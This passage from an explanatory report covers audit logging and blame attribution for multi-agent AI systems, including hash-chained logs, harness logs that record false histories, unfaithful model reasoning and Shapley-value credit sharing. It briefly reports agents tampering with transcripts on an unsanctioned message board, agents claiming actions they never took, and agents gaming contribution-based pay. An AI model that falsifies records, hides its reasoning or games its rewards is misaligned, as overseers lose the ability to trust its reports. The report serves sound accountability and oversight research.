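In one test, researchers edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's hash, but batching caught those too. Only anchoring exposed a "fork", in which the log's owner keeps two internally consistent versions and shows them to different people.

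### What anchoring costs, and when it needs a blockchain

The full recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. These amounts hardly matter next to a bank transfer or a call to a language model.

Anchoring costs more because the recorder publishes each Rₜ on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation used for this in 100 transactions on a test network, then projected the fees for 100,000 entries, assuming one entry per second and an ether price of $2,500.

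| Entries per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum itself | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The time between anchors matters because an intruder, or the log's owner, can rewrite any entry made since the last anchor. If each of the 3,000 invoices produced ten entries, anchoring the entries in batches of 100 on the cheaper network would cost about 70 cents.

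Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a similar design but reports no measurements. Brömme starts from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Investigators found attempts to edit or delete the transcripts. A company would anchor payments, approvals and permission changes immediately, and routine messages in periodic batches. A gateway would also number the entries, because anchors may reach a blockchain in a different order from the events. An anchor shows only that an entry existed by a certain time.

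A blockchain is useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone else to hold the hashes. The wholesaler and the vendor have a contract, so they can name a timestamping service in it, or the vendor can email the latest hash to the wholesaler every hour. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that such services may be cheaper and simpler between parties who have agreed on an auditor. They did not test their system against one.

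### Two histories, one log

Hash chains and anchors protect what is in a log, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness is not one of their goals.

Zhao turns this limit into a proof. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the company in March. The agent's log contains emails a and b, each with a valid approval. Two histories fit this log:

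- the agent sent only a and b, so the claim is true;
- the agent also sent email c, which nobody had approved, and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.

An auditor who reads only this log has the same evidence in both histories and must give the same verdict. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing, chaining and anchoring the log doesn't help, because entries a and b are genuine in both histories.

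A mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through would distinguish the two histories, if someone other than the agent's operator runs it. It would list two emails in the first case and three in the second.

Breaches are easier to prove than compliance. If the claim is that an agent sent no email without approval, one authenticated email without an approval contradicts it, however many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have shown any unapproved email and show none. But the auditor can establish that an approval is missing only if the list of approvals has no gaps. In one of Zhao's examples, a server has lost its approvals for the hour in which an email was sent. The right verdict on that email is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate failing.

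The proof assumes that the company may leave actions out of its log but never invents them. That assumption is reasonable for breaches, since few companies would fabricate evidence against themselves. But agents sometimes report actions they never took, so an auditor should confirm even an apparent breach with a second source.

In the invoice job, the claim might be that the agent paid no debt twice. Two transfers for one delivery would disprove this, provided the delivery records are complete enough to rule out a second delivery. To support the claim, the wholesaler needs complete statements for every account the agent could pay from. Tallam argues that even partial evidence can set bounds on what a system did. For example, if the bank enforces a limit of 500 euros per payment from an account, a missing entry in that account's statement cannot conceal a transfer of 5,000 euros.

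### The log that passed its own check

A hash chain can show that a log hasn't been altered since it was written, but not that it was true to begin with. Zhao cites an experiment that demonstrates this, *Hearsay* (2026), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues tested a coding harness called aider. A harness is the software that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its log. They gave aider a hash chain and then made it record false histories as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsehoods.

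The hash chain was bound to fail because the entries were false before the harness sealed them. The outside log recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. A program then compared the two logs. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the outside log, and had invented or changed anything that appeared only in its own.

Dai and colleagues then ran harder tests, in which the program saw one unfamiliar record at a time. On runs with a model from a third company, using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set in five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions named beforehand. That number fell to one after the researchers added more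 exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records.

Careful readers did much worse. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The models could usually identify the fault in the agent's work from its record, so a plausible explanation of a failure does not show that the record is complete.

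Records can also have gaps that no one introduced. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this or a similar problem, it lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with the third company's model. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A customer therefore has to ask for a second record.

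The second record also has limits, because traffic between a harness and a model shows only what each sent to the other, which may be false. In one test, the researchers changed a failed result into a pass before it reached the model, so the false result appeared in both the harness's log and the recorded traffic. The outside log revealed the change in all 11 relevant runs, but only because it had also recorded how the test program ended. For payments, the equivalent is the bank's own record of the transfer.

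The operator of the outside log must also be honest. This is a problem if the vendor runs both the agent and the log, but the company that hosts the model may have its own copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the hosting company's copies of 708 calls, and each matched the outside log exactly. All of these tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer jobs may present other difficulties.

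### Reasons that a model gives

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not be a reliable record of why they acted. Researchers have tested this by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the hint appears in the model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research in which models often followed the hint but left it out of their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

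A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Even reasoning that may be unfaithful can give an investigator a lead. If the paying agent wrote that it was repeating a transfer because the bank had not replied, the investigator can look for the delay in the bank's records. The explanation is good evidence only if those records confirm it. Reasons an agent gives afterwards, such as the "confession" in the PocketOS case, call for even more caution.

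Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that the form of reasoning varies between models, that logging it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a provider's contract may prohibit it. The recorder's "intent" field contains only the proposed action.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their life. High-risk systems include those for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) and those in certain regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose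 logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers with logs under their control. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

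These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents. Its supervision covers, with exceptions, systems built by the same company as the underlying model and systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

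An agent that matches and pays a wholesaler's invoices does not obviously fall into any high-risk category, so the Act may never require its vendor to keep a log. Six months would also be short for a contract dispute, since English law, for example, generally allows six years to sue for breach. The wholesaler's contract should therefore require the vendor to keep logs for longer than six months.

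### Logs as evidence in court

A court decides whether it may consider a record (admissibility) and how much to believe it (weight). Hashes mostly help with admissibility. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that an electronic copy is identical to the original, usually by showing that their hashes match. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp from a supervised provider gives the correct time and that the data has not changed since. An ordinary entry on a public blockchain gets no such presumption, so a European company may gain more from a qualified timestamp.

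None of this proves that the entry was true when the software wrote it. English courts long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Courts convicted hundreds of Post Office branch managers, in many cases largely on records from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty. The managers had little access to the evidence that could have exposed the faults.

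Dai and colleagues named their paper after the courtroom rule against hearsay, which is only loosely comparable. In US federal courts, hearsay is an out-of-court statement by a person, offered to prove that what it says is true. Entries that software generates automatically often fall outside that definition, and the parties then argue about whether the software was reliable. A party can also generally use its opponent's statements against it. The vendor's log is therefore most useful to the wholesaler when it shows a mistake, and least persuasive when the vendor uses it to show there was none. The same caution applies to the audit trails that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission mentioned in his speech about AI companies.

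Unlike an auditor, a court can't leave a case undecided. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the party with the burden of proof loses, usually the one claiming compensation, so the wholesaler could lose because the vendor kept poor records. Courts can sometimes hold the deliberate destruction of evidence against a party, and EU product liability rules let them order disclosure, but neither helps much if the vendor never recorded the event. A contract could shift this risk by providing that if the vendor fails to produce the agreed records for a wrong payment within ten days, both sides will treat the vendor as having caused it.

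### Privacy, trade secrets and erasure

A complete log of the invoice job would contain names, bank details and prices, and perhaps the vendor's instructions to its agents. Data protection law favours keeping less of this information for less time, and the vendor has a commercial reason to show as little as possible.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool, in the log. The full content is stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each entry. In a dispute over three entries out of a thousand, the vendor can hand over three keys, and the auditor can check that the decrypted content matches the hashes in the log. This protects other customers' data and the vendor's methods. The check works only if the vendor still has the content and cooperates, since a hash without the content proves only that something existed.

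Encryption also offers a way to erase content without breaking the chain. If the vendor destroys the key, nobody can read the content, even in old backups, but the hashes remain and can still be verified. In the Flight Recorder, software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted entry key can be derived again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the batch key must be destroyed. By their formula, however, anyone with the system's master secret can recalculate the batch key. Permanent erasure would need keys that nobody can derive from a surviving secret, and erasing one person's data without losing the rest of the batch would need such a key for each entry.

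Kodathala describes a simpler approach in the aiAuthZ gateway, which deletes the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the row, its hashes and the decision to allow or block the action. The gateway also records the deletion in the chain. This avoids the problem of derived keys, but it doesn't delete copies in backups.

Neither method guarantees compliance with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that compliance depends partly on whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. A hash can be linked to a person because someone who suspects that an entry contains only a particular phone number can hash that number and check whether it matches the stored hash. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, if the vendor later destroys that value too.

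Erasing an entry removes evidence of its contents that either side may need in a dispute. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim. A sensible schedule for the invoice job would keep payment details until claims expire, delete most other content sooner, and stop all deletion once either side reports a dispute.

### Which records would settle the invoice dispute

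For the 40 duplicate payments, each important fact should have a record that the party who benefits from it did not write alone.

| Point in dispute | Record that would settle it | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier receive the money twice? | Every transfer, with account, amount, time and payment identifier | The bank |
| Was there only one debt? | Orders and delivery records | The wholesaler and the supplier |
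| Did the wholesaler supply a file twice? | The hash and arrival time of each file | The wholesaler, with a signed receipt from the vendor |
| Did the reading agent misread a number? | The file, the number it returned, and the model version | The vendor, with the model provider's copy of the call |
| Did the matching agent pair two copies with one order? | The orders it retrieved and the pairs it returned | The wholesaler's gateway and the vendor |
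| Did the paying agent repeat a transfer? | Each request and the bank's reply | The wholesaler's gateway and the bank |
| Did a manager approve the payment? | The decision, its time, and what the screen showed | The wholesaler's gateway, with a copy for the vendor |

Suppose the bank's statement shows two transfers to one supplier, 40 seconds apart and with different identifiers. The gateway's records show that the bank's reply to the first request arrived after 50 seconds. The paying agent almost certainly repeated the transfer because it had not yet received that reply. If the vendor's log contains only one request, the log is incomplete, even if every hash in it verifies.

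A duplicate invoice paid nine days later under a slightly different number needs other evidence. If the two files have the same hash, the same file entered the system twice, and the wholesaler's mail server can show whether the supplier sent it twice. If the hashes differ, the files may still show the same invoice, because a scan and an emailed original never have the same hash. Someone then has to open both files and compare them with the numbers the reading agent returned.

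The wholesaler runs the gateway and has its own reasons to rewrite that log, so each company should send the other the latest hash of its log every hour. The model provider sets its own retention period and may delete its copies before the other records are gone. The contract should therefore require the vendor to request those copies as soon as the wholesaler reports a wrong payment.

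## Dividing credit and blame among several agents

Even when the records are complete, someone has to read them and decide which agent went wrong. The vendor in the invoice job needs to know which agent to repair. If the agents that read, match and pay belong to different companies, the companies also have to divide the fee and the loss. Failure tracing is the search for the agent and the step that made a job fail. A contribution share is the part of a joint result's value that goes to one participant.

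### Finding the step that went wrong

Engineers usually trace failures by hand, which is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do it instead. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems, which were mostly answering questions by searching the web and reading files. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 of the logs come from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from Magentic-One, a system designed by people. The algorithm's teams took at most ten steps per job, while Magentic-One took up to 130.

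Each log has a label that gives one agent and one step, the "decisive error". A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several such steps, the label gives the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers.

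The first results were poor. GPT-4o, then a leading model, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the short logs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing. On the longest logs, every method scored close to zero.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that newer models do much better. The long logs are from Magentic-One.

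| Model | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The differences between these models mean little because the samples are small. The percentages all match whole numbers of cases out of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of each set, which implies that Opus 4.8 found 11 faulty steps on the long logs and Opus 5 found 10. Finding 11 out of 28 is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 58%. All five models name the right agent more often than the right step, so that gap is more reliable, though it's easier to name the right agent by luck because a log has far fewer agents than steps.

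### Information that a model holds but does not state

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model that answers poorly has missed the error. They ran seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, over the logs and recorded the numbers each model computed internally at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise the faulty step from those numbers alone. The probe scores every step in a new log and picks the one with the highest score.

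For Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of the short logs and 29% of the long ones, while the best way of asking the model found it in 14% and 7%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They narrowed it by linking the parts of the model whose attention settles on the faulty step to the parts that write the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's score on the short logs to 30%.

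However, the probe had an advantage over the model that answered questions, because only the probe learned from labelled logs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, so a probe could gain something just by learning where errors usually occur. The improvement after the researchers changed the model is better evidence that the model holds usable information, though they also used labelled logs to choose which parts to link. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, and the researchers did not test whether large models have the same gap.

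### Disagreement about the right answer

Real jobs are often longer than those in Who&When. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the original error. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a hotel's nightly price for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

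The best of six methods found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs and the responsible agent in 51.1%. Always naming the agent most often responsible in that type of job would have been right 40.3% of the time, only 10.8 percentage points less often.

Trained annotators also disagreed. When two of them examined the same run independently, they chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the comparisons, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the differences before the labels became final, but a model answer marked wrong may sometimes be one that a careful person would also have given.

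How much people agree depends on the task. Annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for the τ²-Bench tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance.

Researchers can avoid arguing over what caused a failure by creating the error themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that its makers produced by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The cause is known, but artificial errors can leave traces that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but had learned to look for the point where one agent, ALFAgent, stopped reasoning. When the researchers added more reasoning after that point, the judges' scores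 fell by up to 99 points. A vendor that advertises a high score for its tracing tool should therefore say what kind of errors it tested the tool on.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition. Suppose the reading agent misreads an invoice number, and the matching agent then fails to notice that the order already has a payment against it. Either agent could have prevented the duplicate payment by working correctly. Under Who&When's rule, the reading agent is responsible because its error came first. Another benchmark, TraceElephant, uses the point at which failure became inevitable, which would be the matching agent's step or a later one. If the vendor hired the matching agent specifically to catch duplicates, it will probably care more about the matching agent's step.

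*LongRCA Bench* sensibly attributes an error in a hand-over to the instruction if the instruction already contained it and the recipient just carried it out. The recipient is responsible only for an error it adds. A contract could use the same rule between a vendor and its subcontractors, with an exception for a subcontractor whose job is to check instructions.

### Using a trace in a dispute

A model's answer can give an engineer a useful lead, but it is a poor basis for charging anyone money at the accuracy measured so far. On the long logs, even the best method identified the wrong step about three times in five.

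An investigator can test the lead by correcting the suspected step and running the job again. In the invoice job, the investigator would give the matching agent the correct invoice number, with payments switched off, and see whether it still proposes the second payment. *TrajAudit* (2026) checked a sample of 30 labels this way. The check supported the view that the labelled steps helped cause the failures, but it could not show that they were the only causes.

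Patterns across many failures are also more reliable than the result for any single failure. In the original Who&When study, all three ways of using GPT-4o correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. The vendor could trace all 40 duplicates and repair the agent identified most often. This works only if the tracing model's mistakes don't consistently point to the same agent.

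Better records also help, since a model can't identify a step that is missing from them. Zheng and colleagues cite the TraceElephant study as showing that access to the full record of a run, rather than just the agents' messages, can substantially improve accuracy.

### The Shapley value

Dividing a fee raises a different problem, because several agents may each have been necessary for the result. Suppose three companies each supply an agent for the invoice job. Agent A reads the invoices, and B and C can each match them to orders. The wholesaler pays the full 6,000 euros if A and at least one of B and C do their work, and nothing otherwise.

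One obvious method is to remove each agent in turn and measure how much value the team loses. Without A, the team loses all 6,000 euros. Without only B or only C, it loses nothing, because the other can do the matching. This method therefore gives A all the credit and B and C none, even though the team would earn nothing if both were removed.

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley published a better method. It calculates how much value each agent would add if the agents joined the team one at a time, then averages that amount over every possible joining order. The average is the agent's share of the credit.

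| Order of joining | Value A adds | Value B adds | Value C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| B, A, C | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In general, let n be the number of agents and v(S) the value that a group S would produce without the others. The Shapley value of agent i is

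φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i in a random order, and the second is the value that i adds to S.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, lists as follows:

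- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole result, here 6,000 euros.
- Symmetry: agents that add the same value to every group get the same share, as B and C do.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a job consists of two parts with separate values, an agent's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

These conditions don't include effort, so companies that want to pay for it need another rule. A receives 4,000 euros because no other agent can read the invoices, even if matching them takes far more work. If C left, A and B would each receive 3,000 euros, so competition from C reduces B's share from 3,000 to 1,000 euros even though B does the same work.

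Before calculating shares, Eslami subtracts each agent's running cost from the value of any group it belongs to. If B spent 1,200 euros on computing, its share would be 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 euros. Eslami also proposes contacting an agent only when its expected added value exceeds its cost. With A and B already at work, C would add nothing, so the vendor would hire it only as a reserve.

### Why reruns are costly and unstable

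The formula needs the value of every possible group of agents, but the job ran only once, with the full team. Three agents form 7 groups, four form 15 and ten form 1,023. The most direct method is to run and score the job with each group. For large teams, researchers can instead estimate the result from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team.

Running the job without an agent also requires deciding what takes its place. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the original log up to the missing agent's first turn. After that, the remaining agents produce new messages, and the missing one either does nothing or is replaced by a fixed standard model. The choice matters for pay, because if a cheap standard model could match most invoices, B would seem to contribute much less with that model in its place than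 with nothing there.

When a system is rerun without one agent, the new messages may differ from the originals for reasons unrelated to that agent's absence. When one message changes, every later agent reads something different and may respond differently. Scoring adds more noise. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model score the same answers three times with its randomness set to zero. On 22% of the scoring criteria, its scores were inconsistent for at least one group of agents.

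### Estimating shares from a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu propose the Semantic Shapley Value, which uses only the log of the original run. It starts from weighted criteria that determine the result's value, such as "names the correct diagnosis". For each criterion, a language model works backwards through the log to identify the earlier statements that the final answer relied on and the agent that produced each one. A program then turns this into a logical formula, removes redundant routes and divides the value among the agents.

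For the invoice job, suppose that B and C both matched the invoices and the log shows that either set of matches would have been enough. The formula is "A and B, or A and C". Writing 1 for an agent that took part and 0 for one that did not, this becomes

f = AB + AC − ABC

The program divides each term's coefficient equally among the agents in that term. A gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 of the fee, or 4,000 euros. B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or 1,000 euros. These are the same shares as before.

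If C had been available but done nothing, the log would contain only the route through A and B. The semantic method would then give A and B 3,000 euros each and C nothing, while the classical method would still give C 1,000 euros for being able to do the work. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods agree under certain conditions, including that everything relevant is observable. A contract that provides for "Shapley shares" should therefore specify whether agents are paid for being available when they do no work.

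The researchers compared the methods on 50 medical questions that three agents answered together. The Semantic Shapley Value used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full calculation because it needs one run instead of seven. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the ranking from the full calculation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.575 for removing one agent at a time and 0.479 for asking a model to estimate the shares. With four agents, the correlation for the Semantic Shapley Value fell to 0.665.

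This test was favourable because the agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, as the proof requires, and the researchers left out criteria on which the scoring model's judgements were contradictory.

The shares depend on which model analyses the log. Jiang and colleagues had five models analyse the same 200 runs and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the reference. The other four ranked the agents similarly, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, but assigned different shares. The differences, summed over all agents, averaged between 0.11 and 0.39. If the shares in each run add up to 1, a difference of 0.39 would move almost a fifth of the fee, or about 1,170 euros in the invoice job, from some agents to others. The models also differed widely on the details, and two of them shared only about 6% of their individual links with the reference.

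The links that a model finds seem to be mostly real. In a separate check, the researchers deleted the statements that an agent had supposedly relied on and had it answer again. This confirmed 149 of 160 links. But the check cannot reveal links that the model missed, and an agent can lose its whole share because of a missed link. In one case, two agents both recognised a skin disease. One wrote that the symptoms "should raise strong suspicion" of it, and the other stated it as the diagnosis. The criterion required a possible diagnosis, so the log-reading model credited only the first agent.

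### Contribution, damage and fault

A contribution share does not measure how much damage an agent can do. Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into each agent's work in turn and recorded how far the team's score fell. In four types of job with a clear division of labour, though, errors in the work of agents with larger shares generally caused larger falls (average correlation of 0.87 for moderate and severe errors).

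There were important exceptions. In one workflow, specialists did all the substantive work and a final agent only combined and formatted it. The final agent's share of the contribution was very low, but corrupting its output could ruin the answer. In the medical safety jobs, the agent that chose the next action had 22% of the contribution, but when the researchers removed each agent in turn, its removal accounted for 78% of the total fall in scores.

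Legal fault depends instead on what each company had promised and how carefully it acted. The paying agent in the invoice job shows how much contribution, potential harm and legal fault can differ. It only passes approved payments to the bank, so a reading of the log might give it almost no share of the result. Yet if it malfunctions, it could send 200,000 euros to the wrong account. And if a payment goes out twice because the bank ignored a repeated identifier that it had promised to recognise, the fault may lie with the bank. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that people may mistake contribution scores for definitive measures of responsibility and assign blame unfairly.

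Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose separate rules for success and failure when training agents. After a success, they would divide the reward by Shapley value. After a failure, they would look for the first error, penalise it and reward later attempts to repair it. They object to treating every step after the first error as wrong, because that would punish an agent for trying to help. They have not tested the proposal, but distinguishing between success and failure in this way is useful in contracts too.

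The wholesaler loses 335 euros when five suppliers each keep a duplicate payment. Suppose that each duplicate happened because the reading agent misread a number and the matching agent then missed the repeat. Under a first-error rule, the company behind the reading agent pays the full 335 euros. The Shapley formula would instead split the loss equally, at 167.50 euros per company, because the loss required both errors. The logs alone don't determine which rule to use, so the companies should agree on one before they know whom it will hurt. Their agreement would only settle how they divide the cost between them, and the law may still allow the wholesaler to claim the whole amount from one company.

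### When shares decide pay

Payments between agents can make cooperation possible. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. One agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. An agent that cares only about its own points will not pull the lever without a payment. Together the two gain 9 points, and neither can succeed alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that leaves therefore pays the other 5.5 points, and both end up with 4.5.

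Under Shapley-Coop, before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and offers or requests a payment accordingly. After the job, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate the final amounts. In the Escape Room, agents without negotiation always failed, and agents with ordinary negotiation sometimes succeeded. Agents that used only the first stage of Shapley-Coop cooperated, but often divided the points unfairly. With both stages, the payments came close to the Shapley values.

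The paper's formula for the final stage has a flaw. It uses the value an agent adds to the full team in place of the value it adds to each smaller group. Since this averages the same number repeatedly, the result is the same as removing one agent at a time, which would give B and C nothing in the invoice job. Negotiation might correct this, but B and C would start with an estimate of zero.

Hua and colleagues also compared rewards with measured contributions in a simulated software company. They measured contribution as a weighted count of lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a simple calculator program, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, though the officer's measured contribution was 5% to 12% and the programmer's was 31% to 47%. For most other roles, the reward was closer to the measured contribution. The gaps could reflect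 problems with the measure as much as with the rewards, because an agent that knew it would earn more for extra lines of code could easily write them.

Eslami lists other ways a self-interested agent might increase its pay. It could avoid difficult jobs, exaggerate its confidence to be chosen, send unnecessary messages to seem useful, or withhold information from other agents. If a model calculates each agent's share from the log, an agent could also learn which phrases earn credit, and the skin disease case shows how much wording can matter.

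The Shapley value protects against some free-riding. Suppose C does no matching and repeats B's results. In a rerun without B, C would have nothing to copy and would earn nothing. The semantic method can reach the same conclusion if the log shows that C's results came from B. If C hides its source, C appears in the log as a second independent matcher worth 1,000 euros.

A company can also increase its share by changing how many agents it appears to have. If A's owner divides it into two agents, one that opens the files and one that extracts the numbers, both are essential. Each has a Shapley value of 2,500 euros, so the owner receives 5,000 euros instead of 4,000 for the same work, while B and C fall to 500 euros each. To prevent this, the parties could calculate shares for companies rather than agents, provided they know who owns each agent.

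Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, designed by economists, each participant's payment depends on how its presence affects everyone else, so it gains nothing by lying about its costs or abilities. But the proof of this assumes that the system always finds the best team and calculates the payments exactly. Eslami says it remains open whether a similar result holds for payments based on estimated shares. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments may also add up to more or less than the available fee.

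Estimated shares could instead help the vendor choose agents for the next job, where an error matters less than in a payment. Eslami simulated a system that picks agents by the value they are expected to add. It achieved 99.5% of the best possible result while using about two of eight agents on average. When the estimates were noisy or the agents' skills combined in ways the method did not account for, that figure fell to as low as 66%. The simulated agents had known skills, so the method could do worse with real ones.

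For now, fixed prices are the safer basis for pay. The vendor could pay the reading agent's owner an agreed amount for each invoice read correctly and the matching agents' owners an agreed amount for each correct match, with deductions for errors. Each company could then check its own payment without relying on a model's estimate of what the others contributed.

### Recording what people and agents did

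People also contribute to most of this work. An accounts manager at the wholesaler decides what to do about mismatches, and a programmer edits what a coding agent wrote. The accounts manager would still remember the job during a rerun, so dividing credit between people and agents depends even more on records made at the time.

Programmers already have records of who contributed to their code. Git, the system in which most of them store it, records a named author for every saved change, called a commit. A line beginning "Co-authored-by" at the end of the commit's message can name further contributors, and some coding agents add themselves this way. The line covers the whole commit, so it does not show which parts the agent wrote. It is also ordinary text that anyone can add or delete.

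The Linux kernel project records an AI agent's help separately from responsibility for the code. Its guidance for AI coding assistants asks contributors to name the agent and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. That person must review the code first and takes responsibility for it.

Agent Trace, a draft specification that the company behind Cursor published in January 2026, records contributions in more detail. For each range of lines in a file, it can record whether the contributor was a human, an AI, a mixture or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. A hash of the lines helps identify them if they move. The specification is not meant to determine who owns the code or how good it is. For images, video and documents, the C2PA standard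 attaches a signed history to the file, which can show that a model generated some or all of the content.

These formats record where the surviving material came from, but not its value. A programmer who rejects 200 faulty lines and changes one digit may have saved the project, but the record shows only one human line. Crediting that work requires the rejected version and the reason for rejecting it.

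The record of each invoice match should also include every earlier version. If the matching agent matched an invoice to the right order and the accounts manager then changed it to the wrong one, the final entry alone could make the error look like the fault of the vendor's agents.

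## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

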